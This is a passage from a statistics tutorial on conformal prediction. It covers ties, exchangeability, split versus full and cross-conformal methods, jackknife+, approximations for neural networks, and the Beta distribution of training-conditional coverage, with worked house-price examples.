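Without ties, coverage is exactly $k/(n+1)$, which exceeds $1-\alpha$ only because $k$ is rounded up. For 90% coverage with 18 calibration examples, $k = \lceil 17.1 \rceil = 18$ and coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19 examples, $k$ is still 18, so coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%, and the threshold is the second-largest score instead of the largest. With 1,000 examples, coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

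This exact figure can also be used to check experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 100 splits of the Boston house prices, each with 99 calibration houses and 25 test houses. With 99 calibration examples there is no rounding, so coverage at the 90% level should average 90% over random splits. They reported 93.6%, 97.5% and 97.7% for their three models using the plain residual, and concluded that the results confirmed the method's validity. But an average over 2,500 such predictions would typically vary by less than one percentage point by chance, so at least the two higher figures are too high to be luck. For the third model, reported coverage fell from 97.7% at the 90% level to 97.2% at the 95% level, which cannot happen on the same splits because the 95% intervals contain the 90% ones. Either the splits were not random or the calculation differed from the published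 description.

Ties can raise coverage much further. If the two largest errors in the house example were both 5.0, one of them would always be in the calibration set, the threshold would be 5.0 in every row, and coverage would be 100%. Ties can have this effect even when the calibration set is large. Suppose a classifier outputs a class but no probabilities, so the score is 0 for its chosen class and 1 for every other. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and plenty of calibration data, a classifier that is right 95% of the time almost always gets a threshold of 0, and its one-label sets have 95% coverage. A classifier that is right 85% of the time gets a threshold of 1, so its sets contain every class and coverage is 100%.

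Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the effect by adding to $k/(n+1)$ the probability that the new score equals at least one calibration score. This can be far too pessimistic. If someone shuffles a data set in which every score occurs exactly twice, and the $n+1$ examples are the whole of it, the new score always has a twin and the bound exceeds 1. A sharper version, which they set as an exercise, counts only ties at the cut-off:

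$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \le 1-\alpha + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of the } n+1 \text{ scores equal to the } k\text{-th smallest of them}\big]}{n+1}.$$

In the data set of twins, coverage exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $2/(n+1)$. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a similar upper bound on coverage, $1-\alpha+d/(n+1)$, where $d$ is the largest possible number of tied scores. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) applies the method to language models arranged in tiers, and some of its measured error rates are well below $\alpha$ because the scores are discrete.

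### Exact coverage by random tie-breaking

A user who wants to remove ties can add a tiny amount of random noise to every score, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests. Coverage is then exactly $k/(n+1)$. The smoothed p-value removes the rounding as well. It draws a number $\xi$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives the candidate label $y$, with score $s = s(X_{n+1}, y)$, the p-value

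$$p_\xi(y) = \frac{\#\{\, i \le n : S_i > s \,\} + \xi\,\big(1 + \#\{\, i \le n : S_i = s \,\}\big)}{n+1}.$$

The set contains the labels with $p_\xi(y) > \alpha$, and its coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into $n+1$ equal slots, one for each score, starting with the largest. A group of $b$ tied scores occupies $b$ neighbouring slots. The new score belongs to that group with probability $b/(n+1)$, and $\xi$ then determines where the p-value falls, uniformly at random, within the group's slots. The p-value of the true label is therefore uniform on the interval, so it is at most $\alpha$ with probability exactly $\alpha$.

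With four calibration houses and $\alpha = 0.15$, the ordinary method has $k = 5$ and always returns the whole real line. With smoothing, a price whose error would exceed all four calibration errors has a p-value of $\xi/5$, which is above 0.15 when $\xi$ is above 0.75. The smoothed method returns the whole line a quarter of the time and the interval based on the largest calibration error otherwise. Coverage is $4/5 + 1/5 \times 1/4$, or exactly 85%.

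Most users would rather keep the extra coverage than make it exact. For the classifier that is right 95% of the time, reaching exactly 90% coverage means randomly removing the predicted class from about one set in nineteen, which leaves those sets empty.

### What has to be exchangeable

The proof uses exchangeability only after fixing the proper training set, and only for the calibration examples and the new one. In the notation of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the condition is that

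$$\big(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}\big) \mid D \quad \text{is exchangeable.}$$

The usual assumption, that all $m+n+1$ examples are i.i.d., is much stronger than necessary. It is also enough for all of them to be exchangeable. Shuffling the last $n+1$ examples while leaving the first $m$ in place then doesn't change the joint distribution, so the last $n+1$ are exchangeable given the first $m$.

The training examples $D$ need not resemble the calibration and new examples. The coverage guarantee holds if the calibration and new examples are exchangeable with each other and independent of $D$. A bank can therefore train a model in one city, then calibrate and use it in another. The user may also do anything with $D$, including discarding awkward examples, trying fifty models on it and choosing the score that gives the best results on it.

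The words "given $D$" are essential. Suppose the calibration and new examples are i.i.d., but the user mistakenly includes the calibration examples in the training data. The $n+1$ examples are still exchangeable on their own, but not given $D$, because $D$ contains the calibration examples and not the new one. The nearest-neighbour model would then get a threshold of zero, because its residuals on its own training data are all zero.

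Papadopoulos and colleagues stated their theorem for i.i.d. data, but their proof requires only that all orderings of the remaining examples be equally likely once the proper training set is fixed. Vovk (2012) stated the result for exchangeable examples and noted that conditional exchangeability is enough for some of the paper's results.

### Exchangeable data that are not i.i.d.

In practice, data that are exchangeable but not independent most often come from sampling without replacement. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) describes an example from drug discovery, where researchers often draw a fixed number of molecules at random from a fixed library and test them in the laboratory.

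The molecules' properties can be fixed rather than drawn from a probability distribution, because all the randomness comes from the selection. If the five houses in the table were the entire population, and someone drew four at random for calibration and predicted the fifth, coverage would still be exactly 4/5. The selection does have to treat every unit alike. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023), which adapts the method to surveys, applies the standard version directly to simple random samples, but not to samples in which some units are more likely to be chosen or whole clusters are drawn together.

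Data can also share an unknown random offset. For example, a thermometer with an unknown fixed bias $B$ gives readings $Y_i = B + E_i$, where the noise terms $E_i$ are independent and identically distributed. The readings are dependent, because a high first reading suggests a high bias and so a high second reading. But swapping two readings doesn't change their joint distribution, since both contain the same $B$.

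Angelopoulos and colleagues give the Gaussian version of this case, with constant objects, as an exercise. Suppose the bias has variance 9, the noise has variance 1, and the score is the distance from the average of the proper training readings. The bias cancels in every score, so with many readings the 90% interval is the training average plus or minus about 1.64. Someone who knew the distribution of a single reading, with variance 10, but had no past readings would need plus or minus 5.2. A statistician who had the past readings and knew the whole Gaussian model could not get a narrower interval than the conformal one. If the noise is not Gaussian, that statistician's interval may not have 90% coverage, but the conformal interval still has its guaranteed coverage.

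If only the training readings came from a different thermometer, the difference between the two thermometers' biases would affect the calibration scores and the new score in the same way, so the intervals would still be valid, though probably wider. If only the new reading came from a different thermometer, it would not be exchangeable with the calibration readings, and the theorem would not apply.

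De Finetti's theorem says that every infinite exchangeable sequence follows the pattern of the thermometer example: it behaves as if a distribution were picked at random and examples were then drawn i.i.d. from it. The theorem does not cover sampling without replacement from the library, because the library eventually runs out. Such sampling also makes numerical draws negatively correlated, which is impossible in an infinite exchangeable sequence with finite variance.

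### How far a score may use the other examples

So far the score has depended only on the proper training set. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the proof still holds if each score uses its own example, the proper training set, and the collection of all $n+1$ calibration and new examples, provided the score does not depend on the order of that collection. The candidate label takes the place of the new example's unknown label.

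Treating the new example differently from the rest breaks the argument. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives an example in which a transformation uses the average of all the variables except the last, and the results are in general no longer exchangeable. The same mistake here would be to measure each label's distance from the average of the calibration labels. That average includes every calibration label but not the new one, so the calibration labels tend to be closer to it. With four i.i.d. calibration labels of variance $v$, the calibration differences have variance $0.75v$ and the new one has $1.25v$, so the threshold tends to be too low.

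Averaging over all five labels, including the candidate, restores the symmetry. But the average and every calibration score then change with each candidate label, so the user can no longer compute one threshold in advance. Full conformal prediction extends the same idea by refitting the whole model for each candidate. Using only the objects of the $n+1$ examples, for instance to put their features on a common scale, takes less computation because the calibration scores then change with each new object but not with each candidate label.

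### What the proof does not need, and what it does not bound

The proof requires no particular model accuracy, data distribution or minimum sample size, so the guarantee is as rigorous for four calibration examples as for four million.

The theorem does not limit the size of the set. A model that predicts a price of zero for every house has scores equal to the prices. At 90% coverage, its interval reaches from zero up to a price that about nine in ten houses do not exceed, and equally far below zero. That interval is valid but almost useless to a lender. The upper bound doesn't rule out such a wide interval, because it limits the probability of coverage, not the width. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the intervals are no wider than they need to be to make up for the model's errors.

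### What the probability averages over

Marginal coverage is an average over calibration sets and new examples. It doesn't need to be averaged over proper training sets, because the bound holds for each one separately. If the training set happens to produce a poor model, the prediction intervals are wide, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it does not protect a user who draws an unlucky one. Suppose 1,000 banks each calibrate a model on their own four houses and then predict the price of one more house, at 80% coverage. About 800 of the intervals will contain the true price. If one bank instead calibrates on four houses and uses the same threshold for 1,000 new ones, the expected number of correct intervals is still 800, but the actual number depends heavily on which four houses it drew. This variation shrinks as the calibration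 set grows if the data are i.i.d., but it may not if they are merely exchangeable. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of new objects, so coverage can be higher for some groups of houses than for others.

Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain the same limit with a bet. Before seeing any examples, a person can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that a 95% prediction set will contain the true label. After seeing the data and the set, they may want to withdraw the offer. The bet is certain to lose if the set is empty and certain to win if it contains every label. Neither case contradicts the 95%, which describes the procedure before the data arrive, not the particular set it produces.

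## Choosing between one split, full conformal prediction and cross-validation

A single split needs only one model fit, but no example can be used both to fit the model and to set the threshold. Full conformal prediction uses every example for both purposes, but refits the model for each candidate label of each new object. Methods based on cross-validation also use every example for both, and need far fewer fits than full conformal prediction but give a weaker guarantee. One split is a good default, and the other methods are worth using mainly when labelled examples are scarce.

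### Full conformal prediction step by step

Let $N = m + n$ be the total number of labelled examples. For a new object $X_{N+1}$, the user takes each candidate label $y$ in turn:

1. Add the example $(X_{N+1}, y)$ to the $N$ labelled ones.
2. Fit the model on all $N+1$ examples.
3. Use this model to compute the score of every example, including the added one.
4. Keep $y$ if the added example's score is at most the $k$-th smallest of the other $N$ scores, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$.

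Suppose four houses sold for 18, 20, 22 and 24, in units of 10,000 dollars, and the model predicts the average price. At $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = 4$, so a candidate price stays in the set unless it is further from the average than all four known prices are.

| Candidate price | Average of all five | Scores of the known prices | Candidate's score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19.6 | 1.6, 0.4, 2.4, 4.4 | 5.6 | no |
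| 16 | 20.0 | 2.0, 0.0, 2.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | yes |
| 21 | 21.0 | 3.0, 1.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 0.0 | yes |
| 26 | 22.0 | 4.0, 2.0, 0.0, 2.0 | 4.0 | yes |
| 30 | 22.8 | 4.8, 2.8, 0.8, 1.2 | 7.2 | no |

The prediction set is [16, 26]. The candidate pulls the average towards itself exactly as each known price does, so the five scores are comparable. When $y$ is the true label, all $N+1$ scores are exchangeable, so the ranking argument for a split also gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ here. The fits with wrong labels affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

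This symmetry requires a lot of computing. For 1,000 new objects and ten possible labels, full conformal prediction needs 10,000 fits, while a single split needs one. If each fit takes a minute, 10,000 fits take about a week. In regression, every real number is a candidate label, so outside some special cases users test a grid of values. A grid of 100 values for 1,000 objects requires 100,000 fits.

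### Other practical differences

Full conformal prediction fits models at prediction time, so whoever makes the predictions needs the training data as well as the model. A hospital sharing such a predictor would have to share its patient records too.

The training procedure must also not depend on the order of the examples, because otherwise it might treat the added example differently from the rest. Neural networks usually violate this requirement because they learn from examples in sequence. An exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues fixes this by randomly shuffling all $N+1$ examples before each fit.

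A split has neither requirement and works with any existing model, including a language model. A user who wants prediction sets for multiple-choice questions needs only the probability the model gives each option and $n$ fresh questions with known answers for calibration. Full conformal prediction would require refitting the language model for every option of every question, which is infeasible. The calibration questions must not appear in the model's training data, which can be hard to check for a commercial model.

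Full conformal prediction can also return useless sets where a split would not. A nearest-neighbour model has zero residuals on its training data, so it fits every candidate label perfectly and the prediction set is the whole real line. The same problem occurs with any model flexible enough to memorize its training labels when the score is the plain residual. One remedy is to score each example with a model fitted on the other $N$, but without a shortcut this multiplies the number of fits again.

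### A split as a special case

A split is formally full conformal prediction with a particular score. Suppose the user has already fitted a model on the $m$ proper training examples and now runs full conformal prediction on the $n$ calibration examples alone. The score may depend on all $n+1$ examples in this run, but the user chooses one that depends only on the existing model and the example being scored. Step 2 then involves no fitting, the calibration scores are the same for every candidate, and a single threshold applies to all new objects.

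Angelopoulos and colleagues also present a more general result. If a method ignores the order of its labelled examples and guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha$ for all exchangeable data, its sets are identical to those of full conformal prediction with some score. Getting smaller sets from such a method while keeping the guarantee therefore means finding a better score.

### What splitting costs

Splitting has two statistical drawbacks. The model learns from $m$ examples instead of $N$, so its errors are usually larger, and the threshold depends on $n$ scores instead of $N$, so it is less precise. The four house prices are an extreme case. A finite threshold for 80% coverage needs at least four calibration examples, which would leave none for fitting. Full conformal prediction uses all four for both fitting and calibration and returns a usable interval.

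With more data, splitting usually makes the prediction sets only moderately larger, but there is no general limit on the increase. *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS* (Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille, 2026) points out that a split's sets can be much larger than the full conformal ones, even though the split's coverage has an upper bound. A weaker model can put the set in the wrong place, and the set must then be larger to reach the same coverage.

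Papadopoulos and colleagues also compared the two approaches in their 2002 tests on Boston house prices, where each split left 382 examples for fitting and 99 for calibration. The table shows median interval widths in thousands of dollars. Both inductive rows use ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) with a polynomial kernel, which lets it fit curves. The scaled score divides each residual by a predicted error size. "Transductive" was then the name for full conformal prediction.

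| Method | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive, plain residual | 9.6 | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| Inductive, scaled score | 9.5 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Transductive, better variant | 7.5 | 9.3 | 18.8 |

With the scaled score, the inductive intervals were about 27% wider than the transductive ones at 90% and 95% confidence, but 17% narrower at 99%. Another transductive variant gave wider intervals than the inductive method at all three levels, with mean widths of 12.4, 16.7 and 28.8 compared with 10.8, 12.7 and 17.5. Using all the data does not ensure narrow intervals if other choices are poor.

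Scaling the score made little difference for this model. It helped most for a model with a different kernel, where it reduced the median width at 99% from 29.4 to 23.5. On a separate data set about computer activity, with labels from 0 to 99, scaling reduced the width at 95% from 11.8 to 10.7.

This experiment is a first demonstration, not a clean test. The scaled-score intervals in the table have a reported coverage of 95.2% at the 90% level, which is implausibly high, as it was with the plain residual. If that figure is right, the intervals were wider than necessary, and the comparison exaggerates how much splitting widens them at that level. The transductive widths also appear to come from earlier papers, which may have divided the data differently.

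### Cross-conformal prediction

Cross-validation divides the data into $K$ parts, called *folds*, and holds out each fold in turn. *Cross-conformal prediction*, which Vovk proposed, uses this procedure to compute conformal scores. For each fold, the user fits a model on the other $K-1$ folds and scores the held-out examples. This takes $K$ fits, no matter how many new objects need prediction sets.

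To test a candidate label, the user compares the new example with each labelled example, using the model fitted without that labelled example's fold. The new example wins a comparison if its score is strictly larger. Write $s_{-i}$ for the score from the model fitted without the fold that contains example $i$. The prediction set is

$$C(X_{N+1}) = \big\{\, y : \#\{\, i \le N : s_{-i}(X_{N+1}, y) > s_{-i}(X_i, Y_i) \,\} < (1-\alpha)(N+1) \,\big\}.$$

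With one calibration set and one model, this rule is the same as the threshold rule. With ten folds, each model trains on 90% of the data, and each of the $N$ examples gets a score. For the 1,000 objects with ten labels, the user fits ten models instead of 10,000 but must run all ten on each new object.

The general guarantee is weaker. If every fold contains a single example, so that $K = N$, coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$. With $K$ folds of equal size, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the bound

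$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{N+1} \in C(X_{N+1})\big) \ge 1 - 2\alpha - 2(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1-1/K}{N/K+1}.$$

With 1,000 examples, ten folds and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound guarantees at least 78.4% coverage. A second bound is tighter when there are many small folds, but it needs a slightly stronger assumption, which i.i.d. data always satisfy. Together, the two bounds guarantee coverage of at least $1-2\alpha-2/\sqrt{N}$. These are worst-case guarantees, and coverage in practice is usually close to $1-\alpha$.

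### Where the factor of two comes from

In a split, one model produces all the scores, so the examples form a single ranking and at most a share $\alpha$ of them can be in the top $\alpha$. Cross-conformal prediction uses different models for different comparisons, so the results can be circular, with example A scoring higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

With nine labelled examples, one new example and $\alpha = 0.4$, the set misses the new example's true label if the new example wins at least $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ of its nine comparisons. In a single ranking without ties, only four of the ten examples can win that many. But if seven examples are arranged in a circle, each beating the next three, and all seven also beat the remaining three, then each of the seven has six wins. Since the new example is equally likely to be any of the ten, the set would miss its label with probability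 70% instead of 40%.

A count shows that things cannot get much worse than this. Suppose every pair among the $N+1$ examples plays one game, with a model fitted on all the others, and $J$ of the examples win at least $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$ games each. The games among these $J$ produce fewer than $J^2/2$ wins, and their games against everyone else produce at most $J(N+1-J)$. Therefore

$$J(1-\alpha)(N+1) \le \frac{J^2}{2} + J(N+1-J), \quad \text{which gives} \quad J \le 2\alpha(N+1).$$

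At most a fraction $2\alpha$ of the examples can win so often, and by exchangeability the new example is one of them with probability at most $2\alpha$. This argument applies when each fold contains one example, and a version with whole folds gives the second bound.

A user who needs a 90% coverage guarantee can run the method with single-example folds at $\alpha = 0.05$, but the larger sets may cancel its advantage over a single split.

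### CV+ and jackknife+

Long before conformal prediction, statisticians used cross-validation to put a margin of error around a prediction. They computed the residual of every held-out example, refitted the model on all the data, and used a high quantile of the residuals as the margin on both sides of its prediction. This often works well, but it can fail completely.

Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an algorithm that predicts 0 if it has an even number of training examples and 1 if it has an odd number. Suppose every label is 0, and there are 15 examples in five folds of three. Each fold's model is trained on 12 examples and predicts 0, so every residual is zero. The final model is trained on all 15 and predicts 1. The interval is therefore the single point 1, which never contains the true label, so coverage is zero. No sensible algorithm behaves like this, but coverage also suffers,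 less severely, whenever removing a few examples changes the fitted model a lot.

*CV+* repairs this by dropping the final model. For each labelled example $i$, let $\hat f_{-i}$ be the model fitted without its fold and $S_i = |Y_i - \hat f_{-i}(X_i)|$ its held-out residual. The user forms $N$ small intervals for the new object,

$$[\hat f_{-i}(X_{N+1}) - S_i,\ \hat f_{-i}(X_{N+1}) + S_i], \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

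With $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$, the CV+ interval runs from the $k$-th largest lower end to the $k$-th smallest upper end. If $k$ exceeds $N$, the interval is the whole real line. *Jackknife+* is CV+ with one example per fold, so it needs $N$ fits.

For the four house prices, leaving out each price in turn gives averages of 22, 21.3, 20.7 and 20, with residuals of 4, 1.3, 1.3 and 4. The small intervals are [18, 26], [20, 22.7], [19.3, 22] and [16, 24]. At $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = 4$, so the jackknife+ interval runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, which is [16, 26]. Full conformal prediction gives the same interval, but it needs one fit for each candidate price, while jackknife+ needs only four fits.

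The CV+ interval contains the cross-conformal set for the absolute residual, so it has the same guarantee. The two are often identical, but cross-conformal prediction can return a set made of separate intervals and works for classification too. For $\alpha$ up to 0.5 and folds of equal size, the CV+ interval contains the median of the $K$ models' predictions. It may not contain the prediction of a model fitted on all the data, which can confuse users who report that prediction alongside the interval.

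### Exact shortcuts for simple models

For some regression models, full conformal prediction needs no grid. In the house-price example, the average with candidate $y$ is $(84+y)/5$, so every residual is a linear function of $y$. The candidate's residual is $0.8y - 16.8$, and that of the house sold for 18 is $1.2 - 0.2y$. Their absolute values are equal only at $y = 18$ and $y = 26$. Membership in the prediction set can change only at values of $y$ where the candidate's score equals another example's score, so solving at most $2N$ linear equations gives the exact set.

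Ridge regression has the same property. Let $\hat f$ be the model fitted on the $N$ labelled examples, $r_i = Y_i - \hat f(X_i)$ its residuals, and $\delta$ the strength of the penalty. Adding the example $(X_{N+1}, y)$ changes the residuals to

$$r_i - \frac{h_i}{1+h_{N+1}}\big(y - \hat f(X_{N+1})\big) \quad \text{for } i \le N, \qquad \frac{y - \hat f(X_{N+1})}{1+h_{N+1}} \quad \text{for the new example,}$$

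where

$$h_i = X_i^\top \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} X_j X_j^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} X_{N+1}$$

measures how strongly a label at the new object affects the prediction for $X_i$. The user fits the model once and then makes a cheap update for each new object. Nouretdinov and colleagues published this shortcut in 2001. In 2019 Lei extended the idea to the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Its residuals follow a different straight line on each of several ranges of $y$. The full guarantee of $1-\alpha$ survives because nothing is approximate.

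For other models, users usually try a grid of candidate labels, but this breaks the symmetry between the labelled examples and the new one, because only the new example's label is rounded in the fit. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which this method has zero coverage, however fine the grid is. The guarantee holds again if the user rounds every label before fitting but computes the scores from the exact labels. A coarse grid then saves computation, but it makes the model less accurate and the intervals wider.

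### Approximating the refit of a neural network

Neural networks have no exact shortcut, but the ridge formulas can be adapted to give an approximate one. In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) train a network once on all the data and estimate how its parameters would change if the new example were added. They treat the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, so the ridge formulas apply with each object replaced by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters.

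They compared this method with splits that used half the training data for calibration. The table gives average interval widths at 90% coverage, and the last column gives the coverage of the approximate full method. Both that method and the scaled split adjust each object's residual for the uncertainty of the network's prediction.

| Data set (examples) | Split, plain residual | Split, scaled score | Approximate full | Coverage of approximate full |
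|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (308) | 2.55 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 87.4% |
| Boston (506) | 10.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 90.6% |
| Energy (768) | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 88.3% |
| Bike (10,886) | 131 | 122 | 99 | 89.4% |
| Protein (45,730) | 13.0 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 87.5% |
| Facebook (81,311) | 16.4 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 90.5% |

The Boston data give a clear comparison because the approximate method achieved its target coverage there. Its intervals were 14% narrower than the plain split's and 11% narrower than the scaled split's. At 99% coverage, the widths were 36.3 for the plain split, 24.7 for the scaled split and 20.5 for the approximate method, so most of the improvement over the plain split came from the better score rather than from avoiding the split. The even split also left the split methods with less data for fitting than many users would choose.

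The other small data sets show larger gains, but some of the difference may come from coverage below 90%. Tailor and colleagues accept the yacht and energy results because their test allows for chance variation in a small data set, but the protein result fails that test. The approximate method has no coverage guarantee because it only estimates the parameters that refitting the network would give.

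A variant restores the $1-\alpha$ guarantee by splitting the data. It trains the network on the proper training set, then runs exact full conformal prediction on the calibration set with the linear version of the network. On the protein data, its coverage was 89.8% and its intervals had a width of 12.7, slightly narrower than those from the plain split. On the Boston data, its intervals had a width of 13.1, wider than those from either split. It did best at drawing boxes around the faces of cats and dogs in photographs, where its average region of uncertainty at a 90% target was 0.0047, against 0.0117 for a plain split. Coverage was about 91% to 92% for both.

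The approximation replaces thousands of fits with one, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row for each parameter, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. This was feasible for the small networks in the table, but for the photographs, Tailor and colleagues had to restrict the calculation to the network's last layer.

### Approximations that keep a guarantee

Razafindrakoto and colleagues keep the full guarantee for a class of kernel models, which fit flexible curves while penalizing complexity. The exact ridge shortcut works for these models only if they minimize squared error. Their method also handles smooth versions of other losses, including robust losses that give outliers less weight and losses for predicting quantiles.

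This method fits one model on all the data and approximates the scores that refitting would give. Its region always contains the full conformal set, so coverage is still at least $1-\alpha$. The region can be wider than the full conformal set, but the method comes with a bound on the difference in size. An earlier approximation by Ndiaye also contained the full set, but had no guarantee on its size.

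The *tournament correction* works with many more models but guarantees coverage of only $1-2\alpha$. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026) observe in *Approximating full conformal prediction* that most shortcuts treat only the new example approximately. For instance, a grid rounds only the new example's label, and a one-step update adds only the new example to a trained model. Their correction compares the new example with each labelled example and gives both the same approximate treatment. A candidate label stays if the new example wins fewer than $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$ comparisons. If the approximation is to leave both examples out of the fit, the method is cross-conformal prediction with one example per fold.

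A simulation compared four approximations on data with 100 training examples and between 20 and 100 features. With few features, the corrected and uncorrected versions had similar widths and coverage. As the number of features approached 100, the fitted models became unstable and the coverage of the uncorrected versions fell far below the 90% target, while that of the corrected versions stayed close to it.

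The correction changed little on a real diabetes data set, where the uncorrected methods already came close to their target coverage. For a grid method with a 90% target, coverage rose from 88.8% to 90.1% and average width from 2.82 to 2.89. For a Bayesian method with an 80% target, coverage stayed at 79.9% and width at 1.86.

The guarantee improves if the scores are stable. Suppose that changing the treatment of one labelled example from exact to approximate moves the new example's score by at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\nu$. If the new example's wins count only when the margin exceeds $2\epsilon$, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-3\sqrt{\nu}$. This bound is useful only when $\nu$ is very small, since even $\nu = 0.0001$ lowers the guaranteed coverage by three percentage points.

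The correction typically takes $N$ times as much computation as the approximation it fixes. For grids, rounding every label takes less computation and guarantees $1-\alpha$ coverage, though the model then learns from coarser labels. The correction is more useful for approximations that have no such simple fix.

### Which method to use

In most cases, the choice depends on the size of the data set and how much computation it takes to fit the model. A split is usually the right choice when there are thousands of examples to spare or the user cannot refit the model. With a few hundred examples and a model that takes seconds to fit, ten-fold CV+ or an exact shortcut can give noticeably narrower intervals than a split.

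| Method | Model fits | General guarantee | Sensible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 1 | $1-\alpha$ | data are plentiful, fitting is expensive, or the model already exists |
| Full conformal prediction | one per candidate label per new object | $1-\alpha$ | data are scarce, there are few labels and new objects, and fitting is very cheap |
| Exact shortcut for ridge regression | 1, plus an update per new object | $1-\alpha$ | a linear or kernel model with squared error suits the data |
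| Cross-conformal prediction or CV+ with $K$ folds | $K$ | slightly below $1-2\alpha$ | data are limited and the user can afford about ten fits |
| Jackknife+ | $N$ | $1-2\alpha$ | data are very scarce and fitting is cheap |
| Gauss–Newton approximation | 1, plus an update per new object | none | a small neural network has little data, and the user can check coverage on test data |
| Kernel approximation | 1, plus a calculation per new object | $1-\alpha$ | a kernel model needs a robust or quantile loss |
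| Tournament correction | typically $N$ times those of the approximation | $1-2\alpha$ | a cheap approximation exists but the model may be unstable |

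## How far one calibrated predictor can stray from its target

Marginal coverage averages over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but the user works with only one. The *training-conditional coverage* of the resulting predictor is its long-run coverage with the training and calibration data fixed, and it can be above or below $1-\alpha$. For i.i.d. data without tied scores, its distribution depends only on $n$ and $\alpha$, so the user can work out in advance how large a shortfall is likely. The user can reduce the likely shortfall with more calibration examples or a stricter threshold.

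### Why errors cluster

All prediction sets in a batch share one threshold, so errors on new examples are dependent even when the examples are i.i.d., as Marques points out.

Counting ranks shows how strong the dependence is. Take the bank that calibrates on four houses at $\alpha = 0.2$, where the threshold is the largest of the four errors. The first new price falls inside its interval with probability 4/5. Suppose it falls outside. The score of the second new house is equally likely to take any of six places among the six scores so far, and four of these places are at or below the threshold, so the probability of coverage drops to 4/6. If the first price had been inside, it would have risen to 5/6. In general, if $j$ of the first $i$ new examples were covered, the probability that the next one is covered is

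$$\frac{k+j}{n+1+i}.$$

Each miss is evidence that the threshold is too low, but with 1,000 calibration examples that evidence is very weak. A single miss lowers the probability that the next prediction set contains the true label from 90.0% to 89.9%.

### The distribution of coverage

Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a new example scores at most $s$, with the trained model held fixed. The prediction set covers the new label when its score is at most the threshold $S_{(k)}$, so the training-conditional coverage is $Q = F(S_{(k)})$. If the scores are i.i.d. from a continuous distribution, the values $F(S_1), \dots, F(S_n)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. $Q$ is then the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, whatever the model and the data. It is at most $u$ exactly when at least $k$ of these numbers are at most $u$, so

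$$\mathbb{P}(Q \le u) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} u^j (1-u)^{n-j}.$$

This is the distribution function of $\text{Beta}(k,\, n+1-k)$, a standard distribution for random proportions. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, the marginal coverage, and its variance is

$$\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

For the bank with four houses, $\mathbb{P}(Q \le u) = u^4$, so one such bank in sixteen has a predictor that covers fewer than half of new prices, although the target is 80%. The next table gives figures for a 90% target.

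| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Coverage that 95% of predictors exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 | 71.7% |
| 99 | 3.0 | 84.7% |
| 999 | 0.95 | 88.4% |
| 9,999 | 0.30 | 89.5% |

The deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many examples. More data make any shortfall below the target smaller but do not remove the risk of one. With 1,000 calibration examples, just under half of all predictors have coverage below the 90% target, because the distribution of coverage is centred almost exactly on it.

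Hulsman (2022) proves in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that when scores are tied, coverage stochastically dominates the Beta distribution, so it is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be without ties.

### Coverage over a finite batch

The Beta distribution describes coverage over an endless supply of new examples. In a batch of $t$ new examples, the number covered also varies because the batch is itself a sample. Marques multiplied the step-by-step probabilities from the ranking argument to find its exact distribution,

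$$\mathbb{P}(j \text{ of } t \text{ covered}) = \binom{t}{j}\, \frac{n!\,(k+j-1)!\,(n-k+t-j)!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!\,(n+t)!}.$$

This is a *Beta-Binomial* distribution. It arises when someone draws a success probability from a Beta distribution and then runs $t$ independent trials with that probability. The parameters are $k$ and $n+1-k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. (The statements of Marques's theorems print the second parameter rounded up, but the proofs correctly round it down.) With $p = k/(n+1)$, the share covered has variance

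$$\frac{p(1-p)}{t} \cdot \frac{n+1+t}{n+2}.$$

As $t$ grows, this variance approaches that of the Beta distribution, and the share covered converges to a random limit with that distribution. For the bank with four houses, the number of correct intervals among 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 164, compared with about 13 if the errors were independent.

### What changes when data are only exchangeable

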